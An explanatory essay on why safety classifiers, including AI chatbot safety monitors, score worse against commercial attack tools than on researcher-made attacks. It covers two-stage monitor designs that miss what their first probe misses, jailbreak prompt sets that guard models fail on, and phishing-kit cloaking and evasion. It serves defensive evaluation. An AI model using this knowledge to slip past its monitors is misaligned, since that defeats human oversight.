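# Why safety classifiers tested on researcher-made attacks do worse against commercial attack tools

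## What is being tested, and against which attacks

A safety classifier is a program that labels an input, a file or an output as harmful or harmless. Examples include spam filters, antivirus engines, deepfake detectors and the programs that screen requests to AI chatbots. Developers usually report how well a classifier does on a test set, but it can do much worse on material from outside that set. For example, on the research datasets from its original publication, the deepfake video detector GenConViT scores a random fake higher than a random real video about 96% of the time. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that this figure was 63% on videos that internet users flagged as suspicious in 2024, where guessing would give 50%.

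Many of the attackers that a classifier faces in real use bought their tools, such as phishing kits or voice-cloning services. Researchers mostly test on attacks that they made or collected. GenConViT's two scores don't show specifically whether a good score on researchers' attacks carries over to commercial products, because nobody recorded which tools made the 2024 videos.

### From score to decision

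Most safety classifiers give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that an operator picks. A mail service, for example, then moves the flagged message to a spam folder, while an antivirus program quarantines the file.

A safety monitor is a safety classifier that checks the inputs or outputs of an AI system in use. The AI company Anthropic runs several on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that these monitors are smaller AI systems, and that when one flags a biology request, the request goes to a less capable model instead. Some monitors work in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a probe that takes little compute reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) on all traffic. Only suspicious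 exchanges go on to a stronger classifier. An attack that the probe misses never reaches the second stage, so the whole system catches at most what the probe catches.

A classifier can go wrong by missing an attack or flagging something harmless. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags; machine-learning papers call this recall, or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The table gives invented counts for one classifier at three thresholds, tested on 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless items.

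| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Harmless items flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 1% | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 100 | 90% | 10% | 0.93 |

Every row uses the same classifier scores with a different threshold. At a lower threshold, the classifier catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items. The AUC (area under the curve) in the last column does not depend on any one threshold, because the curve plots detection rate against false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the share of pairs, each made of one attack and one harmless item, in which the attack has the higher score. With 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless items there are 100,000 pairs, so if the attack scores higher in 93,000 of them, the AUC is 0.93. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.0, and random scores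 give 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than harmless items.

A detection rate can be very misleading without a false positive rate. UFD, an image detector, caught 67% of the fakes in its original tests and 99.9% of those in Deepfake-Eval-2024, but only because it labelled almost everything in Deepfake-Eval-2024 as fake. Its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.56.

AUC can flatter a classifier too, since it takes in thresholds that no operator would choose. The invented classifier has a respectable 0.93, yet at the strictest threshold in the table it catches only 30 attacks in 100. Operators of monitors do work in that region. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the two-stage design, gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. (This is not quite a false positive rate, because some of the refused exchanges may have been real attacks.)

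How strict a classifier should be depends on which error does more harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes cybersecurity classifiers that deliberately block many probably harmless requests, which the company calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This is in effect a lower threshold. Retraining is different because it can change the order in which a classifier ranks items, and therefore its AUC. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. It did not publish detection rates from before and after, so outsiders cannot tell whether the retrained classifier misses more attacks.

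The meaning of "false positive" can also vary between sources. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and defines them as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Under that definition, a harmless request that is blocked because it falls inside a deliberate safety margin may not count as a false positive.

### Where the attacks come from

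A researcher-made attack is a sample that researchers built to test or train a classifier. The most technical method is optimisation, in which software changes an input little by little and keeps the changes that lower the classifier's score. A researcher with full access to the model can use its gradient, which gives the direction of change that lowers the score fastest. The result is an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular classifier under test. Most of this literature allows only small changes, such as to the pixels of a photograph, as Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) note in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. This restriction makes defences easy to compare by the share of altered samples each still classifies correctly.

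Scripted edits are cruder because a program applies the same alteration to every sample, such as recompressing an image or adding noise to a recording, regardless of which classifier is being tested. For chatbots, researchers also fill in templates or write prompts by hand. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available safety monitors, partly with 145 new prompts, many of them framed as business or research requests.

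Researchers often use a public dataset instead of building their own attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, and found that 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks. One reason, according to Raza (2026) in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, is that a well-known dataset comes with ready-made comparisons, while anyone who introduces a new one must first persuade reviewers that the data are sound.

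A commercial attack tool is a ready-made product or service that lets people get past a classifier without expertise, whether or not the seller intended that use. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 online discussion in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained where the expense in cybercrime lies. He argued that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than optimising an evasive sample. A seller can pay that cost once and spread it over all the buyers.

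For malware, the relevant product is the packer, which compresses or encrypts a program file that unpacks itself when run. Honest developers also use packers, to shrink their software or protect it from copying. Criminals can also buy crypting, a service meant to keep antivirus programs from recognising malware. American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains in this trade in May 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas said in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* that email addresses and other data connected the services to known ransomware groups.

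Phishing kits supply fake sign-in pages to people who want to steal passwords. One kit, RaccoonO365, was sold by subscription, and Microsoft (2025) described it as putting cybercrime within reach of virtually anyone. A larger kit, Tycoon 2FA, had a main developer, partners who handled marketing, payments and technical support, and customers with limited expertise. According to Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026), by mid-2025 Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts the company blocked.

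That figure matters for testing because when one product supplies most of the attacks, a classifier's result on that product largely determines its detection rate in use, however well it does on the rest. A set's attack distribution is the kinds of attack in it and their proportions. The 62% is a share of the phishing Microsoft caught, and phishing that got past its filters could have a different distribution. The distribution also changes over time. Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it had seized 330 of Tycoon 2FA's domains, and it has seen attackers switch to a substitute when a popular tool goes down.

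Criminals buy delivery tools separately from the phishing kit. Bulk mailers, which shops and newsletters also use, send one message to long lists of addresses. Microsoft found criminals using Tycoon 2FA with RedVDS, a service that rented out cheap virtual computers, to deliver their campaigns. A phishing email that reaches a spam filter may therefore carry traces of two or three products, and a test based only on the kit would miss some of them.

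Other tools work on media and text. Face-swap and voice-cloning services put one person's face or voice into a recording. Their customers include film-makers, advertisers, and fraudsters who want to impersonate a victim's relative or pass an identity check. A humanizer is an online service that rewrites AI-made text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Students are among the customers for this service.

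Sellers on criminal forums also offer paid access to chatbots. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) found that they were priced much like ordinary software, with advertisements in the free version and subscription tiers for extras such as image generation. Buyers need little skill or money, and sellers advertised almost every notable tool as helping with phishing. The seller of Xanthorox advertised it as a custom-built AI for attacks, but the group reported in February 2026 that it ran on third-party and commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Text from such a service presumably looks to a detector much like other text from the same models.

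### Three comparisons that often get merged

Writers on this subject tend to treat at least three different comparisons as a single gap between research and the real world. Most studies compare laboratory material with in-the-wild samples, or familiar attacks with unfamiliar ones. Fewer directly compare researcher-made attacks with commercial tools. The sections below name the comparison each study makes.

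A study comparing researcher-made attacks with commercial ones should change only the tool and keep the classifier, the harmless items and the content of the attacks the same. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *DF26*. They took real clips of people speaking in public, wrote a matching prompt for each with the help of an AI model, and used three open-source and four commercial video generators to produce fakes. The detector DFD-FCG had an AUC of 0.574 on the open-source generators and 0.345 on the commercial ones. For another detector, PwTF-DVD, the figures were 0.705 and 0.483.

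A drop of about 22 points in both is hard to dismiss, but the two sets differed in more than the tool's origin. Only the open-source set included videos that started from a frame of the real clip and a group of official statements. The commercial generators also had higher ratings on a public leaderboard, so the detectors may have done worse because the videos were better, not because they came from commercial tools. An open-source generator from a company like Alibaba or Tencent is also not quite a researcher-made attack.

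The distinction between laboratory and in-the-wild samples concerns where the sample was found. An in-the-wild sample is an attack collected from real circulation, and the tool that made it is often unknown. GenConViT's two scores belong to this comparison. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) calls the gap between benchmark and deployed performance well documented, but the studies it cites for this concern in-the-wild material, so they do not isolate commercial tools either. Shykula and colleagues point out that without a record of the generator, it is difficult to tell whether a detector failed because of the tool, the compression, the scene or something else. Laboratory samples are not necessarily researcher-made. The commercial videos in DF26 came from a platform to which the researchers had bought access, and a fake in circulation may come from free research code.

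Whether an attack is familiar depends on the classifier's training data and not, in principle, on who made the attack or where it turned up. A widely used commercial packer can be thoroughly familiar to an antivirus engine. All the detectors in DF26 were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of manipulated faces. One of them, DFD-FCG, still had an AUC of 0.943 on a newer collection of face swaps and talking faces, but only 0.498 on DF26's fully generated scenes, which were a different kind of fake.

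In Young's tests, Qwen3Guard-8B, a monitor from Alibaba, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of the new ones. For IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was only 6.5 points. The public group contained 500 jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules) from real use in 2022 and 2023, whereas researchers made the new prompts. Young suspects that the public prompts, or close variants of them, were in the monitors' training data, so the higher scores on them may not mean that real attacks are easier to catch. Young infers this from the size of the gap, but the new prompts were also written to be subtle, which would have lowered the scores on its own.

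## Why a score on one set of attacks may not hold for another

A detection rate is an average, so it depends on which attacks are in the set as well as on the classifier. Sort the attacks into kinds, for instance by the tool that made them. If p is a kind's share of all the attacks, and d is the classifier's detection rate on that kind, then the overall detection rate D is

D = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

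with one term for each of the n kinds. The shares, which make up the attack distribution, add up to 1. The table works through an invented case in which researchers tested a classifier on equal numbers of attacks of kinds A and B, while real attackers mostly send a third kind, C.

| Kind | Detection rate | Share of test set | Points added in the test | Share in use | Points added in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
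| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5 | 20% | 19 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 45 | 10% | 9 |
| C | 40% | none | 0 | 70% | 28 |
| All | | | 92.5 | | 56 |

The detection rate falls from 92.5% to 56%, although the same classifier still catches A and B as well as before. The test result was correct, but the test covered only A and B, which make up 30% of what attackers would send. Even someone who knew the share of each attack type in actual use could have predicted only a rate between 28% (if the classifier missed all of C) and 98% (if it caught all of C).

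### Four causes of a drop

A score on one set of attacks can differ from the score on another because the tested kinds occur in different proportions. This has little effect in the example. A is twice as common as B in use, and on those two kinds alone the classifier would catch 93.3%, slightly more than in the test. Any mixture of A and B would give a rate between 90% and 95%, so a rate of 56% must have another cause. Proportions matter more when the classifier's rates on different kinds are far apart. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on Young's new ones. It would score 85% on a set with nine public prompts for every new one, and 62% on an even split.

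The score can also fall because the test set lacks a kind of attack that appears in use, which accounts for the whole fall in the example. A kind of attack can also change while keeping its name, as when a phishing kit gets a new version. If the classifier caught only 60% of the new version of A, the overall rate in use would drop by another seven points, to 49%. The new version could count as a changed kind or a missing one, depending on how finely one sorts the attacks.

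The remaining cause is the threshold, which developers usually set so that the classifier flags few of the harmless items they have. If harmless items in use tend to score higher, false alarms will increase, and an operator who raises the threshold to stop them will lower the detection rate for every kind of attack. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) suggests the size of this effect with a spam filter experiment on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. When losing a legitimate message was treated as ten times as bad as letting a spam message through, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. At a hundred times as bad it missed 124, and at a thousand times 165. The detection rate fell from 80% to 66% on the same messages, only because the filter required a higher probability of spam before flagging a message.

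All four causes involve distribution shift, a difference between the data developers built or tested a classifier on and the data it receives in use. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for dividing a drop in performance among the first three. In one of its examples, a model that predicts whether a person has a job was correct for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but only 61% in Maryland.

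Their method trains a second classifier to tell the two states' records apart. The records that it cannot place with confidence are typical of both states, and they serve as a shared population for comparing like with like. The drop then splits into three steps:

- from West Virginia to the shared population, which is large if Maryland has more of the people whom the model already found hard;
- from West Virginia's outcomes to Maryland's within the shared population, which is large if similar people are less predictably employed in Maryland;
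- from the shared population to Maryland, which is large if Maryland has people of a sort that the training data hardly contained.

The method also works with other ways of grouping the data. If the groups are kinds of attack, the steps correspond to changes in the proportions of each kind, changes within a kind, and missing kinds. Cai and colleagues recommend reweighting the old data for the first, collecting new labels or measuring new features for the second, and collecting examples of the new cases for the third. The method treats the model and its threshold as fixed, so the fourth cause needs a separate check. It also needs labelled examples from actual use, which a developer with only a research test set does not have.

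An average detection rate can also hide a sharp drop in a small group of attacks. If a rare kind makes up 1% of attacks and the classifier misses all of them, the overall rate falls by at most one percentage point, even if those attacks would do the most damage. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore proposes first looking for subgroups where performance has dropped sharply, then trying to explain the drop. An expert decides beforehand how large the group and the drop must be to merit attention.

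### Why a classifier can miss a whole kind

When a classifier catches 95% of one kind of phishing email and 40% of another, the reason is often a spurious feature, a trait that goes with the label in the test data but not in real use. In training, a classifier picks up whatever separates the attacks from the harmless items, and traits that come from how researchers gathered the data may separate them just as well as harmfulness does. If one script produced all the attacks, for example, it will leave some trace that identifies them. The classifier will then do well on test attacks from the same script but may miss those from a commercial tool that leaves no such trace. Researchers have measured spurious features in both malware classifiers and prompt classifiers.

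Dalvi and colleagues tested a naive Bayes classifier, a simple type of spam filter that was standard at the time. It scores each word by how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores. The words' meanings don't affect the result. All the legitimate messages came from a linguistics mailing list, so linguistics terms presumably counted as evidence that a message was legitimate, which would be of little use for filtering an accountant's mail.

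When Dalvi and colleagues tried such a filter on a second collection of spam and legitimate messages about conferences and jobs, it did only marginally worse than a filter trained on that collection. Conference announcements may share a good deal of academic vocabulary with a linguistics list, so this was perhaps not a very hard test. Still, a classifier that relies partly on spurious features can do well on new data if its other features are predictive enough there.

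### Does surviving the strongest attacks settle the matter?

There is an argument that would make the attack distribution irrelevant. Nobody can list every kind of attack in advance, but that may be unnecessary if the test includes the worst. A classifier that withstands an expert with full access to its workings should surely withstand a fraudster with a monthly subscription. The argument has three premises:

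1. Whatever the commercial tool can do to an input, the research attacker can do too.
2. Of all the inputs open to the research attacker, the test found the ones that the classifier handles worst.
3. The classifier caught those.

If all three are true, the classifier must catch everything the tool produces. The first premise is the most open to doubt. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, state this premise more generally, writing that a more powerful adversary "can always mimic a weaker one". They use it to spot faulty experiments. If a defence seems to do better against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier than against one who knows little, the researchers probably ran the stronger attack badly.

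A defence that holds against one attacker should also hold against another if the first attacker has all the second's options. But research attackers often lack options that a product has. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all gave the attacker a random item from a dataset and allowed only changes smaller than a fixed amount. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel would exceed this limit for most images, although hardly anyone would notice.

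Real attackers work under different limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because viewers don't mind. A spammer can write a message from scratch instead of altering a given one, as long as the advertisement gets across. A malware author has similar freedom as long as the program still works. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, but found no convincing example.

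Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for images of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attempts to break it within the limits it was designed for. They went outside those limits by altering only the background of each image, by as much as they liked, so that the digit stayed legible. The defence failed every time. In another test they drew a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model, and typically needed about six tries to cause an error. Handwritten digits are a toy problem, but these results show that attacks cannot be ranked on a single scale of strength, since the best defence against one kind of attack can still fail against a random line.

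Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, found the same thing with photographs. They trained image classifiers to resist slight changes to every pixel, then tested them on that attack and six others, including simulated fog and snow. A score of 100 means a classifier does as well as the best one trained specifically against that attack. Training against changes four times as large raised the score on the familiar attack from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average on the other six from 42.3 to 37.5. Anyone who chose between these two classifiers by their scores on the familiar attack would have picked the one that did worse on average against the other six. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which covers 32 attacks of five types, also reports that resistance to one type can reduce resistance to another.

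Training against one kind of attack can still improve results on others. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, training against small changes measured in a different way raised the average on the six unfamiliar attacks to 50.7. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) describes an addition to the training procedure that used only one family of attacks but improved results on several others, such as warping the image.

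Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) studied a question closer to commercial tools: whether unrealistic attacks can prepare a classifier for realistic ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, they examined three fields and got a different answer in each. They counted an attack as realistic if its result could exist outside the laboratory, such as a malware file that still runs.

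| What the classifier does | Caught or classified correctly under realistic attack, with ordinary training | After training on unrealistic attacks | After training on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects traffic from hijacked computers (one of three datasets) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Labels tweets as offensive or not | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Detects Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

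With the network traffic, both kinds of attack changed the data in nearly the same direction and relied mainly on the same feature, so defending against one also defended against the other. The malware attacks had much less in common, and using four times as many unrealistic examples did not help. Researchers still have a clear reason to use unrealistic attacks, since a realistic malware sample took 45 seconds to make and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds. These results concern training, and the realistic attacks were also made by researchers. But the results suggest that a research attack can stand in for a commercial tool if it changes the same features in the same way, which someone would have to check for each field.

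Defenders of the argument have a good reply: remove the limits on the research attacker. The attacker could then crop, rewrite, re-record or compress the input in any combination, choosing each step based on how the classifier responded to the last. If this search includes every change that commercial products make, the first premise is true again, and nobody needs to buy the products.

The second premise then becomes the problem, because a wider search is harder to do well. Even under the narrow rules, Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later turned out to be weaker than first reported. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the problem is worse with language models. Research on chatbots has mostly abandoned the old limits and allows any prompt. But text changes a word or character at a time, so a search program has no smooth slope to follow towards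 a stronger attack, and no formula measures how harmful an answer is. Automated search found worse failures in image classifiers than people did, but Rando and colleagues report that people still did better than the programs against chatbots. They also give the opposing view that the work is harder because researchers are finally studying real attackers instead of a toy problem. Both views can be true, since the attacks have become more realistic and it has become harder to know whether a test found the worst of them.

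The third premise is often false anyway, since the strongest attacks defeat many classifiers. Failing such a test is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform against cheap tools. A classifier that an expert can always beat might still catch nearly everything that ordinary buyers send. Evtimov and colleagues examined machine-learning systems with millions of users and thought unsophisticated attacks were more likely than expert ones, though just as hard to defend against.

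Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argues separately in their paper that researchers should try to approximate the conditions a model will meet, without assuming that attackers are always present or never present. One image classifier in the paper makes more mistakes than an undefended model on ordinary images but fewer under attack, so it is the better choice only if attackers of the specified type are present at least 7.1% of the time. The calculation is the same weighted sum, with ordinary inputs as one of the kinds.

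### How sellers, buyers and filters react to one another

So far the shares and detection rates have been fixed, but in practice attackers respond to the classifier and its operators respond to the attackers. Dalvi and colleagues were among the first to treat this as a game. In their simplest version, a spammer loses 1 point for each word added to a message and gains 20 points if the message gets through. The spammer adds the fewest words that bring the message's score below the filter's threshold. If that would take more than 20 words, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

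Against this spammer, the filter missed all 481 spam messages, where it had missed 94 before. The researchers then built a filter that accounts for the disguise. For each incoming message, it identifies which spam messages a sender could easily have turned into that one, and counts their probability towards spam. It missed 93, and false positives fell from two to none. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164. No real spammers took part, and both sides knew each other's costs exactly, so the recovery in particular is probably better than a real filter could achieve.

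Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers don't know a filter perfectly and must first learn about it. They showed that attackers can do this efficiently for simple filters. It may still be too much trouble for an individual fraudster, but a seller can spread the cost over all the buyers. The seller is therefore better placed to test the product's output on any detector that is on sale or free to use, and to change the product when the output is flagged. Research datasets aren't revised in this way. Commercial tools should therefore do best against popular detectors that anybody can try, and less well against a private detector or a service that closes accounts after a few suspicious inputs. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew a system thoroughly seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so limiting the number of attempts should help.

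However, buyers' demands may well make a commercial tool easier to catch than a research attack. A cloned voice has to sound like the victim's relative, and a student wants an essay good enough to hand in, so a seller cannot use many of the distortions a researcher can. The output must also be cheap, which gives the seller little reason to pay for an elaborate search if something simpler gets past the detectors customers face.

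Another weakness of a product with many users is that a defender can collect samples of its output and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is possible with any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model, because the procedure produces a fixed distribution of inputs. A mass-market tool is such a procedure until its seller changes it. If kind C in the first table is the output of one popular product, and a classifier update raises the detection rate for kind C from 40% to 90%, the overall rate rises from 56% to 91%. Without such a product, the defender might need dozens of separate updates to gain as much.

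Sellers can make this harder by varying the output from one customer to the next. Sophos's Konstantin Berlin described this engineering as the expensive part of the business. Defenders may also have to hold back if honest people use the same product, as with packers, because an update that recognises the product will flag them too. Updates can also be slow. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, other software often depended on a particular pattern in a model's outputs, so engineers could not simply swap in a new model, and known weaknesses persisted for long periods. The engineers found it quicker to put separate defences in front of the main model than to change it.

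After a classifier is updated, the seller can change the attack tool in response. Dritsoula (2017) noted that finding the best classifier against an attacker who adapts and has realistic aims was still an open problem more than a decade after Dalvi and colleagues' paper. When Dalvi and colleagues ran their game between a spammer and a filter for many rounds, with the spammer adding words, it never settled. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, and the filter learned that these words now appeared in spam. The spammer then dropped them, so they became signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to using them. The filter's results alternated between two values, so a test in any one round would have been a poor guide to the next.

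## What attackers are seen to use, and what research papers test

Dalvi and colleagues' game had no real spammers in it, but the Spam Archive has collected real junk mail since 1998, using addresses that exist only to attract it. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran 2.2 million of these messages through six versions of the free spam filter SpamAssassin, released from 2002 to 2009.

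SpamAssassin relies heavily on handwritten rules. Each rule checks for one trait, such as a subject line in capitals, and adds points to the message's score if the message has it. The usual threshold for marking a message as spam is 5 points. In every release but the last, the new rules matched spam best around the year they came out and less well afterwards. The 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

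Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice which traits a filter detects and drop them, but not all spammers did so. After SpamAssassin began to detect faulty Outlook message identifiers, the share of spam containing them fell from 23% to 1%. The share with illegal characters in the subject line, another trait SpamAssassin detected, rose from 1% to 5%.

Pu and Webb found a similar mixture in 2006, when they tracked how often spam triggered 495 SpamAssassin tests. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, reports that in Pu and Webb's data 48% of the traits had died out or nearly so, 13% held steady and 39% followed no simple pattern. Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise on 169,274 spam messages that reached South African mail servers from 2003 to 2007, and got 51%, 31% and 18% respectively. The two sets of figures are only loosely comparable, because Pu and Webb had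 not published their definitions and Irwin and Friedman had to write new ones.

Some of these traits probably came from bulk-mailing software. A program normally writes a message's identifier, so a badly faked Outlook identifier is better evidence about the mailer than about its user. The fall from 23% to 1% may have happened because a few popular mailers changed or fell out of use, rather than because thousands of spammers separately changed their habits. Guerra and colleagues suggest old bulk-mail software as one reason why outdated styles of spam persist. Even in 2010, the newest release was the best match for only about 60% of messages. The archive does not record which mailer sent each message, so nobody can calculate a detection rate for each product.

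Guerra and colleagues also sorted the messages into four groups by which releases flagged them. The table shows detection rates for four of the six releases, and the bottom row is the average across groups, weighted by each group's share of the archive.

| Group of messages | Share of archive | 2002 release | 2005 release | 2007 release | 2009 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most releases catch them | 41% | 57% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
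| Only the last two releases catch them | 36% | 7% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Only the last release catches them | 12% | 18% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| No release catches many | 11% | 17% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

SpamAssassin's 2005 release did well on the first group but missed most of the second, which later grew to almost half of all spam. Updates could also make detection worse. The 2007 release caught a third of the last group, and its successor caught none. Most of that group dates from before 2002, and Guerra and colleagues observe that SpamAssassin's developers mainly wrote rules for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of all spam. If an old mailer came back into use, more of its spam might therefore get past the newer filter than the older one.

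These detection rates have several limitations. The researchers formed the groups from the filters' own verdicts, which makes the differences between rows larger. They also switched off the rules that consult outside blocklists, so a working installation would have caught more. The 2009 release came out after nearly all the messages were sent, so its developers had the benefit of hindsight. The archive holds no legitimate mail, so there are no false positive rates to accompany the detection rates.

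There is also evidence that spam changes slowly. Guerra and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis by Sullivan, who reduced the SpamAssassin results for 2,500 messages to two dimensions. The dimension that stayed constant over time held 70% of the information, and the one that changed held 16%. This may still be consistent with the table, because a filter with a fixed threshold of 5 points can lose many detections when a few traits disappear, if those traits pushed messages over the threshold.

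Public collections also misrepresent the proportion of spam in live mail. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, reports that one site received about 146 spam messages a week in 2002, give or take 55, and argues that the share of spam in a mailbox changes significantly over time. To reproduce those changes, a researcher would need personal email arranged by date, and Fawcett knew of no public set. The share of spam affects how many of the flagged messages are really spam, which operators consider when choosing a threshold, but it does not change the detection rate at a fixed threshold.

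### Phishing kits and live phishing pages

The best recent record of a real attack product is a study of phishing kits. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 732 came from a security company's daily feed and 589 from a public repository, with 21 appearing in both.

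Most of the kits were simple. The researchers found no evasion mechanism in 284 of them, or 22%. The most common mechanism, found in 600 kits, was a list of internet addresses to block, many of which belonged to cloud and security companies, search engines and universities. This technique, called cloaking, hides the page from automated scanners, so a classifier that would recognise the page may never receive it. A laboratory test that gives every page directly to the classifier does not include cloaking.

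The kits also shared a lot of code. The same set of blocking files appeared in 126 kits, and 276 were identical in structure to other kits. Ousat and colleagues conclude that such predictable tools make phishing easier to detect. They may well be right, but they measured how similar the kits were and did not run a detector on the resulting pages. They also warn that small differences between related kits could mislead detectors that compare pages by appearance, and that undetected kits may be more sophisticated. They do not separate purchased kits from free ones, and their collection ends in 2023, two years before Tycoon 2FA dominated the phishing that Microsoft blocked.

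Phishing emails that got past filters look rather different. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer in place. The researchers had to build a system that could overcome cloaking to examine these messages, and they describe sophisticated evasion as increasing. Simple kits can still be common among all the kits that defenders collect, because this study covers only emails that the filters missed. Those emails alone cannot give a detection rate, which also requires the number of emails that the filters stopped.

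Collecting phishing pages for a test set is hard. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, searched five dataset-hosting sites and found 63 phishing datasets, only six of which included the pages' code as well as their addresses. Those six were small, outdated or full of errors. A phishing page may be gone within hours, and a slow collector then saves the hosting company's takedown notice and labels it "phishing". Cloaking can also cause mislabeling by showing the collector a harmless page. A classifier is then marked wrong for correctly calling such a page harmless, and one that has learned to associate takedown notices with phishing scores too high.

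Dalton and colleagues at the software company OpenText collected pages from July 2024 to December 2025, usually within minutes of a report. They used ordinary browsers with varied IP addresses to get past cloaking. Their harmless pages came partly from the browsing records of more than six million users, which should resemble real traffic more closely than a general web crawl. The phishing pages still came from lists of reported URLs, so this dataset also lacks unreported ones.

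They also criticize public datasets for containing far too much phishing. Suppose a detector catches 95% of phishing pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half the test pages are phishing, 99% of its alarms are correct. If 5% are phishing, 83% of alarms are correct, and if 0.05% are, fewer than one in twenty alarms is correct. At 0.05%, an operator would have to raise the detector's threshold, which would lower its detection rate. Dalton and colleagues therefore built test sets with phishing shares from 0.05% to 5%.

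Dalton and colleagues also removed test pages that closely resembled training pages. When researchers split a dataset at random, pages from one kit can end up in both the training and test sets. The classifier is then tested on near-copies of its training pages, and its score overstates how well it handles new attacks. But criminals keep putting up pages from familiar kits, and Ousat and colleagues expect this reuse to help defenders. A test without near-copies may therefore understate the overall detection rate in use. It makes sense to report the detection rate on new attacks separately from the overall rate.

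Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness*, argue that developers need to evaluate phishing detectors on real-world data to learn how well they perform. Some detectors match a page's logo to a list of brands, and these lists go out of date when companies redesign their logos. The researchers also examined 6,000 failures by hand and found attackers using relatively simple strategies, including leaving the logo out.

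### Pages that confused a commercial detector

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked at technology or security companies, made the fullest attempt to find real attackers using methods from research papers. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

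The researchers then obtained records from a security company whose phishing detector used several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and referred those it could not classify confidently to human analysts. The referred pages included 9,174 for the 40 most heavily targeted web domains. Two of the researchers searched these for possible deliberate attempts to confuse the classifiers, and stopped after about 4,600 pages, when they had found 100 examples.

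The attackers behind the 100 pages used simple tricks, often several at once. They changed the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23, and cropped part of the image in 20. Phishers have used methods like these for decades against software that reads text from images. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had computed a gradient to make any of the pages.

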